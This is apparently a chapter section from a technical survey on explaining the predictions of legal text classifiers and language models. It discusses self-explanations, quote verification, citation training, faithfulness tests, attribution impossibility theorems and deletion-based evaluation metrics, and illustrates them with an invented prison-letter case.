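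Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, applied this approach to cases from Indian courts and the ECtHR. They gave the generative models GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B the text of one statute and at most 25 sentences from a case. In one version, the model listed what the case and the statute had in common, stated whether the statute applied, and explained its answer in no more than two sentences. Raters scored the explanations from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (satisfactory). The averages ranged from 1.71 to 1.95, and raters found only 4 of 150 explanations from GPT-4o mini unacceptable.

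These scores measure plausibility, and the raters were co-authors of the paper. They rated only explanations of correct labels, not the explanations of wrong labels that a lawyer would most need to catch. On the ECtHR cases, more than half of the articles that GPT-4o mini called applicable were wrong.

### Extracting quotes before the label

A system can instead collect its evidence first:

1. The model reads the document and copies out passages relevant to the legal question.
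2. Software searches the source for each passage, records its position, and discards any passage it can't find.
3. The model receives the remaining quotes and writes a label and an explanation that cites them.

Quotes also give the reader something to check. The Default Assistant built by Worledge and colleagues cites quotes and tables from the court filings in its explanations. An earlier paper on the tool, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), says that these let experts verify its recommendations. *Gavel* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal cases, prompts the model to support each item with verbatim snippets and the name of their source document.

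The search in step 2, called string matching, is necessary because a generative model generates a quotation rather than copying it, and may change the wording. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used a language model to extract facts from criminal judgments. The model occasionally made up text, particularly around special characters and unusual legal terms, and a verification step removed these errors.

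String matching usually has to ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, and it may also need to tolerate errors in scanned documents. But too much tolerance can let through a quote with a different meaning. In the example about the letter, changing "without consent" to "with consent" removes only three of the sentence's 39 characters, so a search that allowed 10% of characters to differ would accept the altered quote. Even an exact match can mislead if it leaves out important words. "Staff opened the letter" passes the search although it omits "without consent", and a quote that omits "the applicant alleged that" could present an allegation as a fact.

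A successful match therefore proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. The words may still be incomplete, fail to support the label in law, or have had no influence on it. The model might extract the entry in the governor's log in step 1 but not use it in step 3. If the whole case file remains in the prompt during step 3, the model may also rely on a passage it never quoted.

Giving the model only the quotes in step 3 rules out that last possibility, though it has the same limits as the select-then-predict models in the previous section. It also means that ablation takes little compute. With three quotes, it takes four runs of the final step, one with all three quotes and one leaving out each quote in turn. The results show how each chosen quote affects the label, but not why the model chose it.

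### Training a model to cite: SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used ablation to train a model to choose better citations. They started with LongCite-8B, a version of the generative model Llama-3.1-8B that already answered questions about long documents with citations. Software numbers the sentences in a document, and after each statement in its answer, the model writes the numbers of the sentences it cites. The reward for a citation is

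reward(E) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E),

where *r* is the statement, *C* is the whole document, *E* is the set of cited sentences, and C \ E is the document without them. The first term is high if the model would write the same statement from the cited sentences alone. The second is low if the model would be unlikely to write it without them. The formula thus combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured with log probabilities.

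For the letter case, we can treat "violation" as the statement and use the invented classifier's probabilities. The probability of "violation" is 0.83 with sentences 2 and 6 alone and 0.60 with the text that remains without them, so the reward for citing them is ln(0.83 / 0.60) = 0.32. If we also cite the log entry in sentence 3, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.20, and the reward rises to 1.46. SelfCite would favour citing all three sentences, because the log entry can replace the direct report that staff opened the letter.

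The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote an answer, and for each statement in it, software sampled ten possible citations from the model. On average, fewer than five of the ten were distinct.
2. Software calculated the reward for each citation and kept the best one.
3. It paired the original answer with the same answer containing the selected citations.
4. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 such pairs with SimPO, a method that makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one.

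The reward tends to favour long citations, since removing more text usually makes the original statement less likely. The researchers therefore excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens. They also added random nearby sentences to some of the rejected citations so that the model wouldn't just learn to cite more. Without this balancing, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and on one set of questions the relevant share of the cited text fell from 82% to 63%.

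Across five sets of questions and summaries, the citation score rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training. Applying step 2 to the trained model's answers raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 68.9 with 256 ablations, but it explained answers from a model without LongCite's citation training.

However, for these scores GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, while the reward measured how much they influenced it. ContextCite's lower score therefore doesn't show that it is worse at finding influential sentences. The results do show that rewarding influence also improved support, at least on these tasks, none of which involved predicting legal outcomes.

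The trained model also writes its citations without running an ablation, so a lawyer who wants to know whether a cited passage affected the label would still have to remove that passage and run the model again.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a related method, training models on one-word explanations constructed to be more faithful than the models' own. The paper calls these explanations "pseudo-ground truth" because no set of explanations is known to be fully faithful.

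### Are self-chosen highlights faithful?

Fayyaz and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the words a model had named and checking whether its label changed. They used three open generative models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, checked claims against evidence, and identified a doctor's specialty from a biography. For every method, the researchers masked as many words in each text as human annotators had marked.

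At first, the test was of little use on the sentence-pair and fact-checking tasks, because the models often gave the same label whatever the text. Masking every word in those tasks changed less than 2% of the labels from Llama-2 and Mistral, so even a faithful highlight would score poorly. The same could happen in legal review if a model answered "Satisfied" for almost every filing.

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the tasks. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed on the sentence-pair task afterwards. Gradient × input, described in the previous section, multiplies each token's gradient by its vector.

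| Model | Self-chosen words | Gradient × input | Random words | Human-marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 41% | 27% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 46% | 28% | 51% |

For Mistral and Llama-3, the words the models chose themselves did worse than random ones. After fine-tuning, gradient × input also beat the self-chosen words for every model on the other two tasks, though by smaller margins.

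Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested four open generative models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on film reviews and on the forced-labour articles, which averaged 945 tokens. They gradually masked words and measured the gap between the probabilities of the correct and alternative answers. Masking the words the models had picked as evidence reduced this gap fastest, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text masked. Those words were generally at least as effective as human-marked words, and the first few were more effective than those from two attribution methods.

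The attribution methods were gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. Both often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker at the beginning of a text. On the forced-labour articles, they also gave high scores to words such as "Reuters" and "By". A model may need a start marker to process a text, so a high score for the marker is not necessarily a mistake, but it doesn't identify any evidence that a lawyer could check.

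Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. An important one is the order in which Brandl and Eberle masked words. A model's list doesn't rank its words, so they repeatedly chose the word, or group of three words, whose removal most reduced the gap, the same quantity they used to measure faithfulness. The attribution methods had to use their own rankings. When they masked the self-chosen words in random order, the effect was weaker.

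The letter case shows why the order of removal matters. Suppose a model names sentences 4, 5 and 6. Brandl and Eberle's method would remove sentence 6 first and record a 0.20 fall in the classifier's probability, although removing sentence 4 has no effect and removing sentence 5 lowers it by only 0.02. Their result shows that a self-chosen highlight can contain influential text, but a reader who receives the whole highlight doesn't know which part is influential.

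The models' training also differed. Fayyaz and colleagues drew their main conclusion from models fine-tuned to improve their labels but not their explanations. Fine-tuning may have changed how the models classified texts without changing their explanations to match. On the sentence-pair task, for example, the overlap between Llama-3's self-chosen words and the human-marked ones fell from 43 to 30 after fine-tuning, while the overlap for gradient × input rose from 45 to 49.

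Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 identified doctors' specialties with 83% accuracy. Masking the words it had chosen as evidence on this task changed 37% of its labels, while masking those chosen by gradient × input changed 29%. This result is closer to what Brandl and Eberle found with unmodified models, including a later version of Llama-3. But Mistral and Llama-2 were also accurate on this task, and gradient × input did better for both.

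Brandl and Eberle tested only correct answers, while Fayyaz and colleagues included mistakes. Their measures also differed, which matters because a probability can fall a long way before the label changes. Together, the studies don't justify a general ranking of self-explanations and attribution methods. A law firm would have to test its own model on its own documents, including cases where the model's label was wrong.

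### Using changed texts to find key words

A model might identify important words better if it first works out how to change its answer. A counterfactual is an edited version of a text that receives a different label. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, compared three ways of using LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o to find key words in reviews:

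- In direct prompting, the model gives the label and its most important words together.
- In the parallel method, it labels the review, writes a counterfactual, and then chooses key words after seeing both versions.
- In the sequential method, it names key words first, writes a counterfactual, and then revises its choice if necessary.

To test the words, Tan and colleagues masked them, asked the same model to fill the gaps in a way that reversed the review's sentiment, and checked whether the model's label changed. The gains from counterfactuals were mostly small. With five key words in long film reviews, LLaMA3-70B's success rate rose from 72% with direct prompting to 75% with the parallel method and 80% with the sequential one. GPT-4o's rates were 68%, 70% and 69%. Each test used 100 reviews, so GPT-4o's rates differ by only one or two reviews.

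The test also favours words whose replacement can easily change the result, even if the original words had little influence. For example, filling a gap with "terrible" could turn a positive review negative. The experiment did not include randomly chosen words, so it's unclear how often replacing those would have had the same effect.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, examined whether models could write counterfactuals that changed their own labels. They tested ten open generative models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This suggests that results from small models may understate what larger ones can do.

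In one version, the model had to name the reasons for its label before editing them. Its edits overlapped more with human-marked passages but were less likely to change the label. Asking for reasons first had made the explanation more plausible but less faithful. A developer who tuned a legal prompt only by asking lawyers which highlights looked best could also make the explanations less faithful without noticing.

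### Predicting the model's behaviour

An explanation can also be useful if it helps a reader predict how the model would treat a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 generative models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model received a short profile, such as a patient's medical details, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then acted as observers. They predicted its answer for a similar profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated

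gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes, so the gain is 30% (0.06 / 0.20).

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

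This benefit might come from any sensible explanation of the answer, rather than from information that only the model has. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 family, and from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. All five families showed a drop, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. But most of the benefit remained when the explanations came from a model with no access to the original model's internal workings.

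About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that explanation. A legal explanation could mislead in the same way if it cited a neutral rule while the label depended on the applicant's sex.

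The study supports using self-explanations as one source of evidence about how current models behave, and it tested much stronger models than the two masking studies. But its texts were short profiles with a few listed features, not case files, and its observers were language models. It also tested whole written explanations, so the results don't show that any particular quotation in them was influential.

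### Turning scores into sentences

A summary can also be based on attribution scores instead of the model's own account. A text with a score for each word is called a saliency map, and putting it into sentences is called saliency map verbalisation. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) explained labels from BERT encoder classifiers that sorted film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. They calculated scores with integrated gradients and turned them into sentences in two ways.

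In one method, software found words and spans with high scores, joined neighbouring ones, and inserted them into sentence templates. The other method gave GPT-3.5 each word with its score in brackets, as in "definitely (0.75)", and instructions for interpreting the scores. GPT-3.5 had not made the prediction, so its summary could be no more faithful to the classifier than the scores were.

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics tried to guess the classifier's label from the text and an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how easy the explanation was to understand. The researchers had removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's summaries.

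| Explanation | Ease, film reviews | Correct guesses, film reviews | Ease, news | Correct guesses, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured heatmap | 4.35 | 91% | 5.02 | 80% |
| Template | 4.67 | 88% | 4.90 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 summary | 5.88 | 94% | 5.77 | 78% |

Readers found GPT-3.5's summaries easiest to understand for both kinds of text, but on news they guessed the label correctly slightly less often than with a heatmap. They particularly liked summaries of the input and associations between words and labels, and cared little about numerical scores. However, GPT-3.5 often adds these associations itself. A summary might link a word to business because the link is generally true, even if the classifier never learned it.

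GPT-3.5 also made errors when reporting the scores. For one news article, it called "group" and "growth" important although they had some of the lowest scores. For a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". String matching would catch the altered quotation but not the false claim about importance, because both words appear in the article.

### What a summary can add or leave out

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) asks reviewers to check whether the material a language model extracts from judgments is correct (contains nothing absent from the source) and complete (includes all the relevant elements). A summary of a highlight has to be correct and complete about the scores as well as the facts.

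Omission is hard to avoid, since a summary that repeated every score would be no easier to read than the scores themselves. Feldhus and colleagues measure omission with coverage, the share of the total attribution score belonging to the words a summary mentions. In the letter case, the three-sentence Shapley values are 0.255 for the opening of the letter, 0.245 for the log entry and 0.20 for the missing justification. A summary that leaves out the log entry covers 0.455 / 0.70, or 65%. Its readers also don't learn that the log entry could replace the direct report.

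A model can combine details from a case into an event that the case does not describe. Pawar and colleagues found an explanation, written by GPT-4o mini or Mistral-7B, that wrongly named several of the victim's relatives as participants in an assault.

A summary may also add legal reasoning. In another case, the explanation said that Article 6, the right to a fair trial, did not apply because the dispute was civil, although the article expressly covers disputes over civil rights. Even a correct statement of law would not show that the model had applied it. Attribution scores can't show this either, because they measure the influence of text and not the rule that connects it to the label.

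A faithful summary of the invented letter case could read:

> The classifier predicts a violation with a probability of 0.90. Removing only the statement that the government gave no justification lowers the probability to 0.70. Removing only the report that staff opened the letter, or only the log entry about it, lowers the probability by 0.05 or less, but removing both lowers it to 0.35. Removing only the earlier convictions makes no difference.

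This leaves out the dismissal of the prisoner's complaint, which changes the probability by only 0.02. An unfaithful summary might be smoother:

> The classifier predicted a violation because the governor opened the prisoner's letter without consent or justification, contrary to Article 8. The prisoner's criminal record did not affect the prediction.

The second summary merges the staff who opened the letter with the governor whose log recorded it. It omits the log entry, so a reader would expect the prediction to fail without the direct report, but the probability would only fall to 0.85. "Contrary to Article 8" suggests that the classifier applied the law, which none of the scores can show. The last sentence is also too strong, because the ablation shows only that removing the convictions from this text changes nothing, and they might matter if other sentences were missing.

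A template would avoid most of these errors by copying sentence numbers and probabilities into fixed wording, such as "Without sentence 6, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70." But the reader would have to work out that sentences 2 and 3 describe the same event, unless the software also tested removing them together.

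## What mathematical results say about highlights

### Facts that overlap and facts that depend on each other

Sentences 2 and 3 of the letter case both report that staff opened the letter, and the invented classifier needs only one of them. A single score per sentence can't show that either one is enough. A second, stricter invented classifier counts the letter as opened only if the direct report and the governor's log are both present. The table compares the two classifiers, with the other four sentences always present. The Shapley values treat sentences 2 and 3 as the only players.

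| | Original classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without 2 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Without 3 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Without 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Shapley value of 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two classifiers have identical Shapley values, but if a court excludes the log entry, the original classifier still gives 0.86 while the strict one falls to 0.36. A lawyer who saw only those values couldn't tell which would happen.

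Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues found the same ambiguity in simple rule-based models whose workings they knew (*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, 2020). One model rates the taste of a beer from the review "Tastes good, refreshing." Either adjective would produce the same rating without the other. Both have a Shapley value of 0.1, which doesn't show whether the model needs both adjectives or just one.

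A separate number can record the difference. The interaction between sentences 2 and 3 is

p(full text) − p(without 2) − p(without 3) + p(without both).

This value is −0.46 for the original classifier, because the sentences overlap, and +0.54 for the strict one, because they depend on each other. It would be zero if the sentences contributed independently.

The interaction also limits how accurate any pair of scores can be. Suppose a reader uses each score to predict the effect of removing its sentence, and the sum of the scores to predict the effect of removing both. For the original classifier, the three errors must total at least 0.46, the size of the interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives an exact minimum error of this kind for a product of many features, and conjectures that this minimum grows exponentially with the number of features.

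In transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and GPT models, a token's effect on the output depends on the other tokens. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that, except in trivial cases, a transformer can't compute its output by adding up a fixed weight for each token. Repeating a word with a positive weight keeps raising an additive model's output, but attention computes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are.

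The proof omits the word-order information that real transformers receive. Leemann and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial data that followed an additive rule. The models' outputs stayed almost constant, instead of rising, as the word "perfect" was repeated.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value, which describes its effect alone, and an importance, which sets its weight relative to other tokens. It predicted the effect of removing up to ten random tokens with as much as 70% less error than the closest competing method. However, on a deletion test with film reviews, ordinary Shapley scores did as well on average, so one score per token may be enough for a rough ranking. SLALOM can't represent every interaction either. Its output is a weighted average, so two facts that don't change it individually can't change it together.

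Other methods search for the interactions themselves. A case of 43 paragraphs has 903 pairs and 12,341 triples, too many to test routinely. *SPEX* (2025) relies on the observation that a few interactions often drive a large language model's output. It uses a technique from signal processing to find them without an exhaustive search. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer runs because it also exploits the tendency that when a large group of segments interacts, smaller groups within it usually matter too.

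### Several correct highlights for one prediction

A system can look for a small set of sentences that is enough to produce the label, instead of scoring every sentence. *What made you do this?* (2018) defines a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the output at or above a chosen threshold when the rest of the input is missing.

In the letter case, sentences 2 and 6 suffice at a threshold of 0.80, with a probability of 0.83, and so do sentences 3 and 6, with 0.82. If no single sentence reaches 0.80, both pairs are minimal, so two tools could highlight different sentences and both be right. Which sentences suffice also depends on the threshold. At 0.85, neither pair does, but sentences 2, 3 and 6 together do, with 0.86.

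Listing several sufficient sets helps, but the method in *What made you do this?* looks for sets that share no features. After it finds sentences 2 and 6, the remaining text gives only 0.60, so it stops and never reports the pair 3 and 6. Camburu and colleagues point out the same limitation in the beer review, where "Tastes" belongs to both sufficient sets.

A sufficient set can also omit conflicting evidence. Another of their models gives the top overall rating to a beer with an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste". The smell and taste cancel out, so the minimal set contains only "amazing" and "appearance". A legal highlight could likewise omit both the government's justification and the evidence against it.

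Overlapping facts can also make explanations change when developers retrain a model. If most training cases contain both a direct report and a log entry, one training run may produce a classifier that relies mainly on the report, and another may produce an equally accurate classifier that relies mainly on the log. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and always place one feature above the other. The core of the proof is that if two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of them.

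Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of feature importance in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models made the rankings much more stable, but meant reporting some features as tied. Their work mainly concerns tables of data and a feature's overall importance, not highlights in a single document. But a law firm that updates its classifier could face a similar problem, where an old file gets different highlights even though its label hasn't changed.

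### Scores that can't predict the effect of a change

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using complete and linear scores to answer some questions about how a model responds to changes can be no better than guessing.

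In their setting, a user wants to distinguish between two ways a model might behave near the actual input. For example, its output might rise or fall as one feature increases. The user sees the scores and must choose. For any decision rule based only on the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it recognises the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, so using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

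The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

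A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it predicts the probability of a violation from the number of days that staff kept a letter. Its output is 0.90 for ten days and averages 0.50 over the baseline cases, so completeness requires a score of 0.40. A second model's output is also 0.90 for ten days, but near that point it falls as the days increase, while the first model's rises. We can adjust the second model's output for much longer or shorter periods so that its baseline average is also 0.50. Both models then have a score of 0.40, so we can't tell from the score whether an eleventh day would raise or lower the probability. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model uses only one feature, that feature must receive the whole sum.

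Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. They used each method's scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did much better on the images.

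The theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for sentences, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values and a sentence is usually either present or absent. But the original and strict classifiers show a similar limit by example, since they have the same Shapley values and respond in opposite ways when the log entry is removed.

Some questions escape the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores describe it correctly. A gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. And a user can simply make the change and run the model again. For models whose output can't change faster than a rate *L*, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that tries *n* random values of one feature within a distance δ. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change in output of at least ε with a probability of at least

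1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs detect the change about 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Testing the effect of one sentence takes far fewer runs. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same text, two runs show the effect of removing the log entry.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for text the model has already written as measures of the prompt's influence. It also tested integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The scores did not add up as completeness requires when the choice of subnetworks could change along the path from the baseline. Fixing that choice greatly reduced the error.

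### Advice about what to change

A person who receives an unfavourable decision may want to know how to get a better one, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats attribution scores as directions for changing the features. The scores provide recourse if they point towards such a change whenever a change within the person's reach would achieve the desired result. They are robust if a small change in the input never causes a sudden large change in the scores.

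Fokkema and colleagues prove that these aims can conflict. For almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can achieve both aims.

The simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose a person can move *x* by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Below −0.25 the person must move left, and above 0.25 must move right. In between, either direction works. A robust score has to pass from negative (left) to positive (right) without a jump, so it is zero somewhere in between. At that point the score doesn't indicate a direction, even though moving either way would work.

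A similar conflict could arise with court filings. Suppose a plaintiff can correct a filing either by amending the complaint or by adding a declaration. A tool that always recommends the smaller change could give different advice to two plaintiffs with nearly identical filings. The difference wouldn't prove that the model had treated them inconsistently. A tool designed to avoid such jumps in advice might give some plaintiffs no useful advice. The theorem concerns features that vary continuously, which words don't, but listing all the options is a practical remedy in both cases. Fokkema and colleagues suggest providing such sets of explanations and show that the conflict disappears for some simple models, including linear classifiers.

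In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and tries to change the facts, but the prisoner can't change what happened to the letter. Contesting a decision requires evidence that it was wrong. They show that LIME and counterfactuals, even combined with sound intuitions about how similar cases should be decided, can reveal only that the model makes an error somewhere near the case.

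There are stronger grounds for reversing a decision when equally good models disagree about the case, the file contains incorrect information, or the decision overlooked a fact that should override it. A highlight might help a lawyer notice incorrect information, for example by marking a date that the software misread. The lawyer would still have to prove the correct date and show that it changes the outcome.

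### The cost of finding the shortest highlight

A court clerk with four minutes for a case would want the shortest highlight that is sufficient, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. An average ContractNLI agreement has about 78 segments, which gives 21 million possible sets of five.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a model's prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. It proves that the task is easy for a perceptron, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, because software only has to rank the inputs by importance and keep enough from the top. The task is NP-complete for decision trees, which means that no known method is fast on every input, and it is harder still for neural networks.

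Replacing hidden text with a fixed mask makes the task easier, but Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that it is still NP-complete for neural networks. In a document of *n* segments, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a sufficient highlight at most n^(1 − ε) times as long as the shortest one, for any fixed ε above zero. Marking every segment gives a highlight at most *n* times as long as the shortest, so no fast method can guarantee much better than marking the whole document unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

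In practice, software can start with a sufficient highlight and test its segments one at a time, dropping each one whose removal keeps the probability above the threshold. This is fast, but the result depends on the order. For example, with a threshold of 0.80 and a starting highlight of sentences 2, 3 and 6, the software ends with sentences 2 and 6 if it tests sentence 3 first, but with sentences 3 and 6 if it tests sentence 2 first. Bassan and colleagues note that their theorems don't determine how long such shortcuts take, although many scale poorly.

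*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier results showing that finding the smallest set of features that could reverse a neural network's prediction is also NP-hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) adds that counterfactuals can be hard even to approximate, and discusses the implications for policymakers. A regulator could reasonably require a highlight to pass a sufficiency test, since checking one with a fixed mask takes a single run of the model. Requiring proof that no shorter highlight exists would be much less realistic.

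### How far the theorems reach

These theorems don't imply that every highlight is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a decision rule by the model on which it performs worst, and Fokkema and colleagues prove only that problematic models exist. A particular legal classifier might be simpler than those models, and its scores more useful.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how simple a class of models must be for explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone left possible. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients become informative if the user knows that they are bounded and can't change too quickly.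 For sufficiently complex classes of models, even a large finite number of explanations doesn't help.

The closest counterfactual is an exception, because every input nearer to the original must have the same label as the original. But practical software usually finds a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave language models to future work. It is also unclear how a lawyer would show that a large language model is simple enough for its explanations to be informative.

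It is more promising to ask a narrower question, such as whether removing any one paragraph changes a fixed classifier's label. Leave-one-out answers this, and for a case of 43 paragraphs another 903 runs cover every pair. Testing pairs would detect the overlap between the direct report and the log entry without assuming that the model is simple. The results don't cover larger groups of paragraphs or other cases. They also describe how the classifier treats shortened texts, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

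## Tests that delete or isolate the highlighted text

Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap can test highlights from any method, including those a model writes itself. The usual formulas appear in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for systems that highlight text. For a text *x*, a highlight *H* and a predicted label with probability *p*,

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without H),

sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(H alone).

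The table applies them to two highlights of the letter case. The original invented classifier gives the full text 0.90.

| Highlight | Probability, highlight alone | Probability, highlight removed | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Adding the log entry in sentence 3 to the highlight narrows the sufficiency gap by only 0.03, but it raises comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.70, because the log entry can replace sentence 2 if left in the text. A small gap with modest comprehensiveness suggests that the rest of the text contains a substitute for something in the highlight.

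Comprehensiveness alone can also mislead. For the strict classifier from the previous section, highlighting sentence 2 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.55. But that classifier also needs the log entry, so the sufficiency gap would be large.

Neither measure penalises long highlights. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that highlighting the entire text scores well on both, although such a highlight is uninformative.

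### Baselines and curves

A raw score is hard to interpret on its own, so the *ERASER* tests include randomly chosen tokens as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's highlights for a BERT-based classifier had an average comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random highlights. On a fact-checking task, highlights from attention weights had a low gap of 0.12, but random highlights had the same gap.

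*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* also compares each score with the model's output for an empty text. If *N* is p(x) − p(empty text), then

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N,

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency gap / N.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If the letter classifier gives an empty text 0.15, *N* is 0.75. The shorter highlight then scores 0.40 for comprehensiveness and 0.91 for sufficiency, and the longer one scores 0.93 and 0.95.

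This correction matters most for labels that depend on the absence of something. In a set of Wikipedia comments, annotators marked almost nothing in comments that contained no personal attack. These nearly empty highlights scored as highly sufficient only because the model predicted "no attack" for almost any short text, and their scores were much lower after normalisation. A classifier that predicts "no violation" by default could make useless highlights seem sufficient in the same way.

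Scores also depend on the length of the highlight. The next table shows the results of removing sentences from the letter case in two orders, one based on the leave-one-out scores and the other on the three-sentence Shapley values.

| Sentences removed | Comprehensiveness, leave-one-out order (6, 2, 3) | Comprehensiveness, Shapley order (2, 3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.55 |
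| Three | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Leave-one-out does better with one sentence, Shapley values do better with two, and they tie with three. A study that tested only one length could favor either method. *ERASER* therefore averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, a summary known as AOPC (area over the perturbation curve). In the letter case, the averages are 0.40 and 0.43. Publishing the whole curve is better because these averages hide the reversal.

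The shape of a curve can also show why a highlight scores as it does. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* proposes shrinking the highlight step by step and tracking sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Dropping irrelevant text changes neither much. Dropping redundant text hardly affects sufficiency but quickly reduces comprehensiveness, as when the letter highlight loses sentence 3. If sufficiency worsens quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, the passages probably affect the prediction only in combination.

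### Comparing different models

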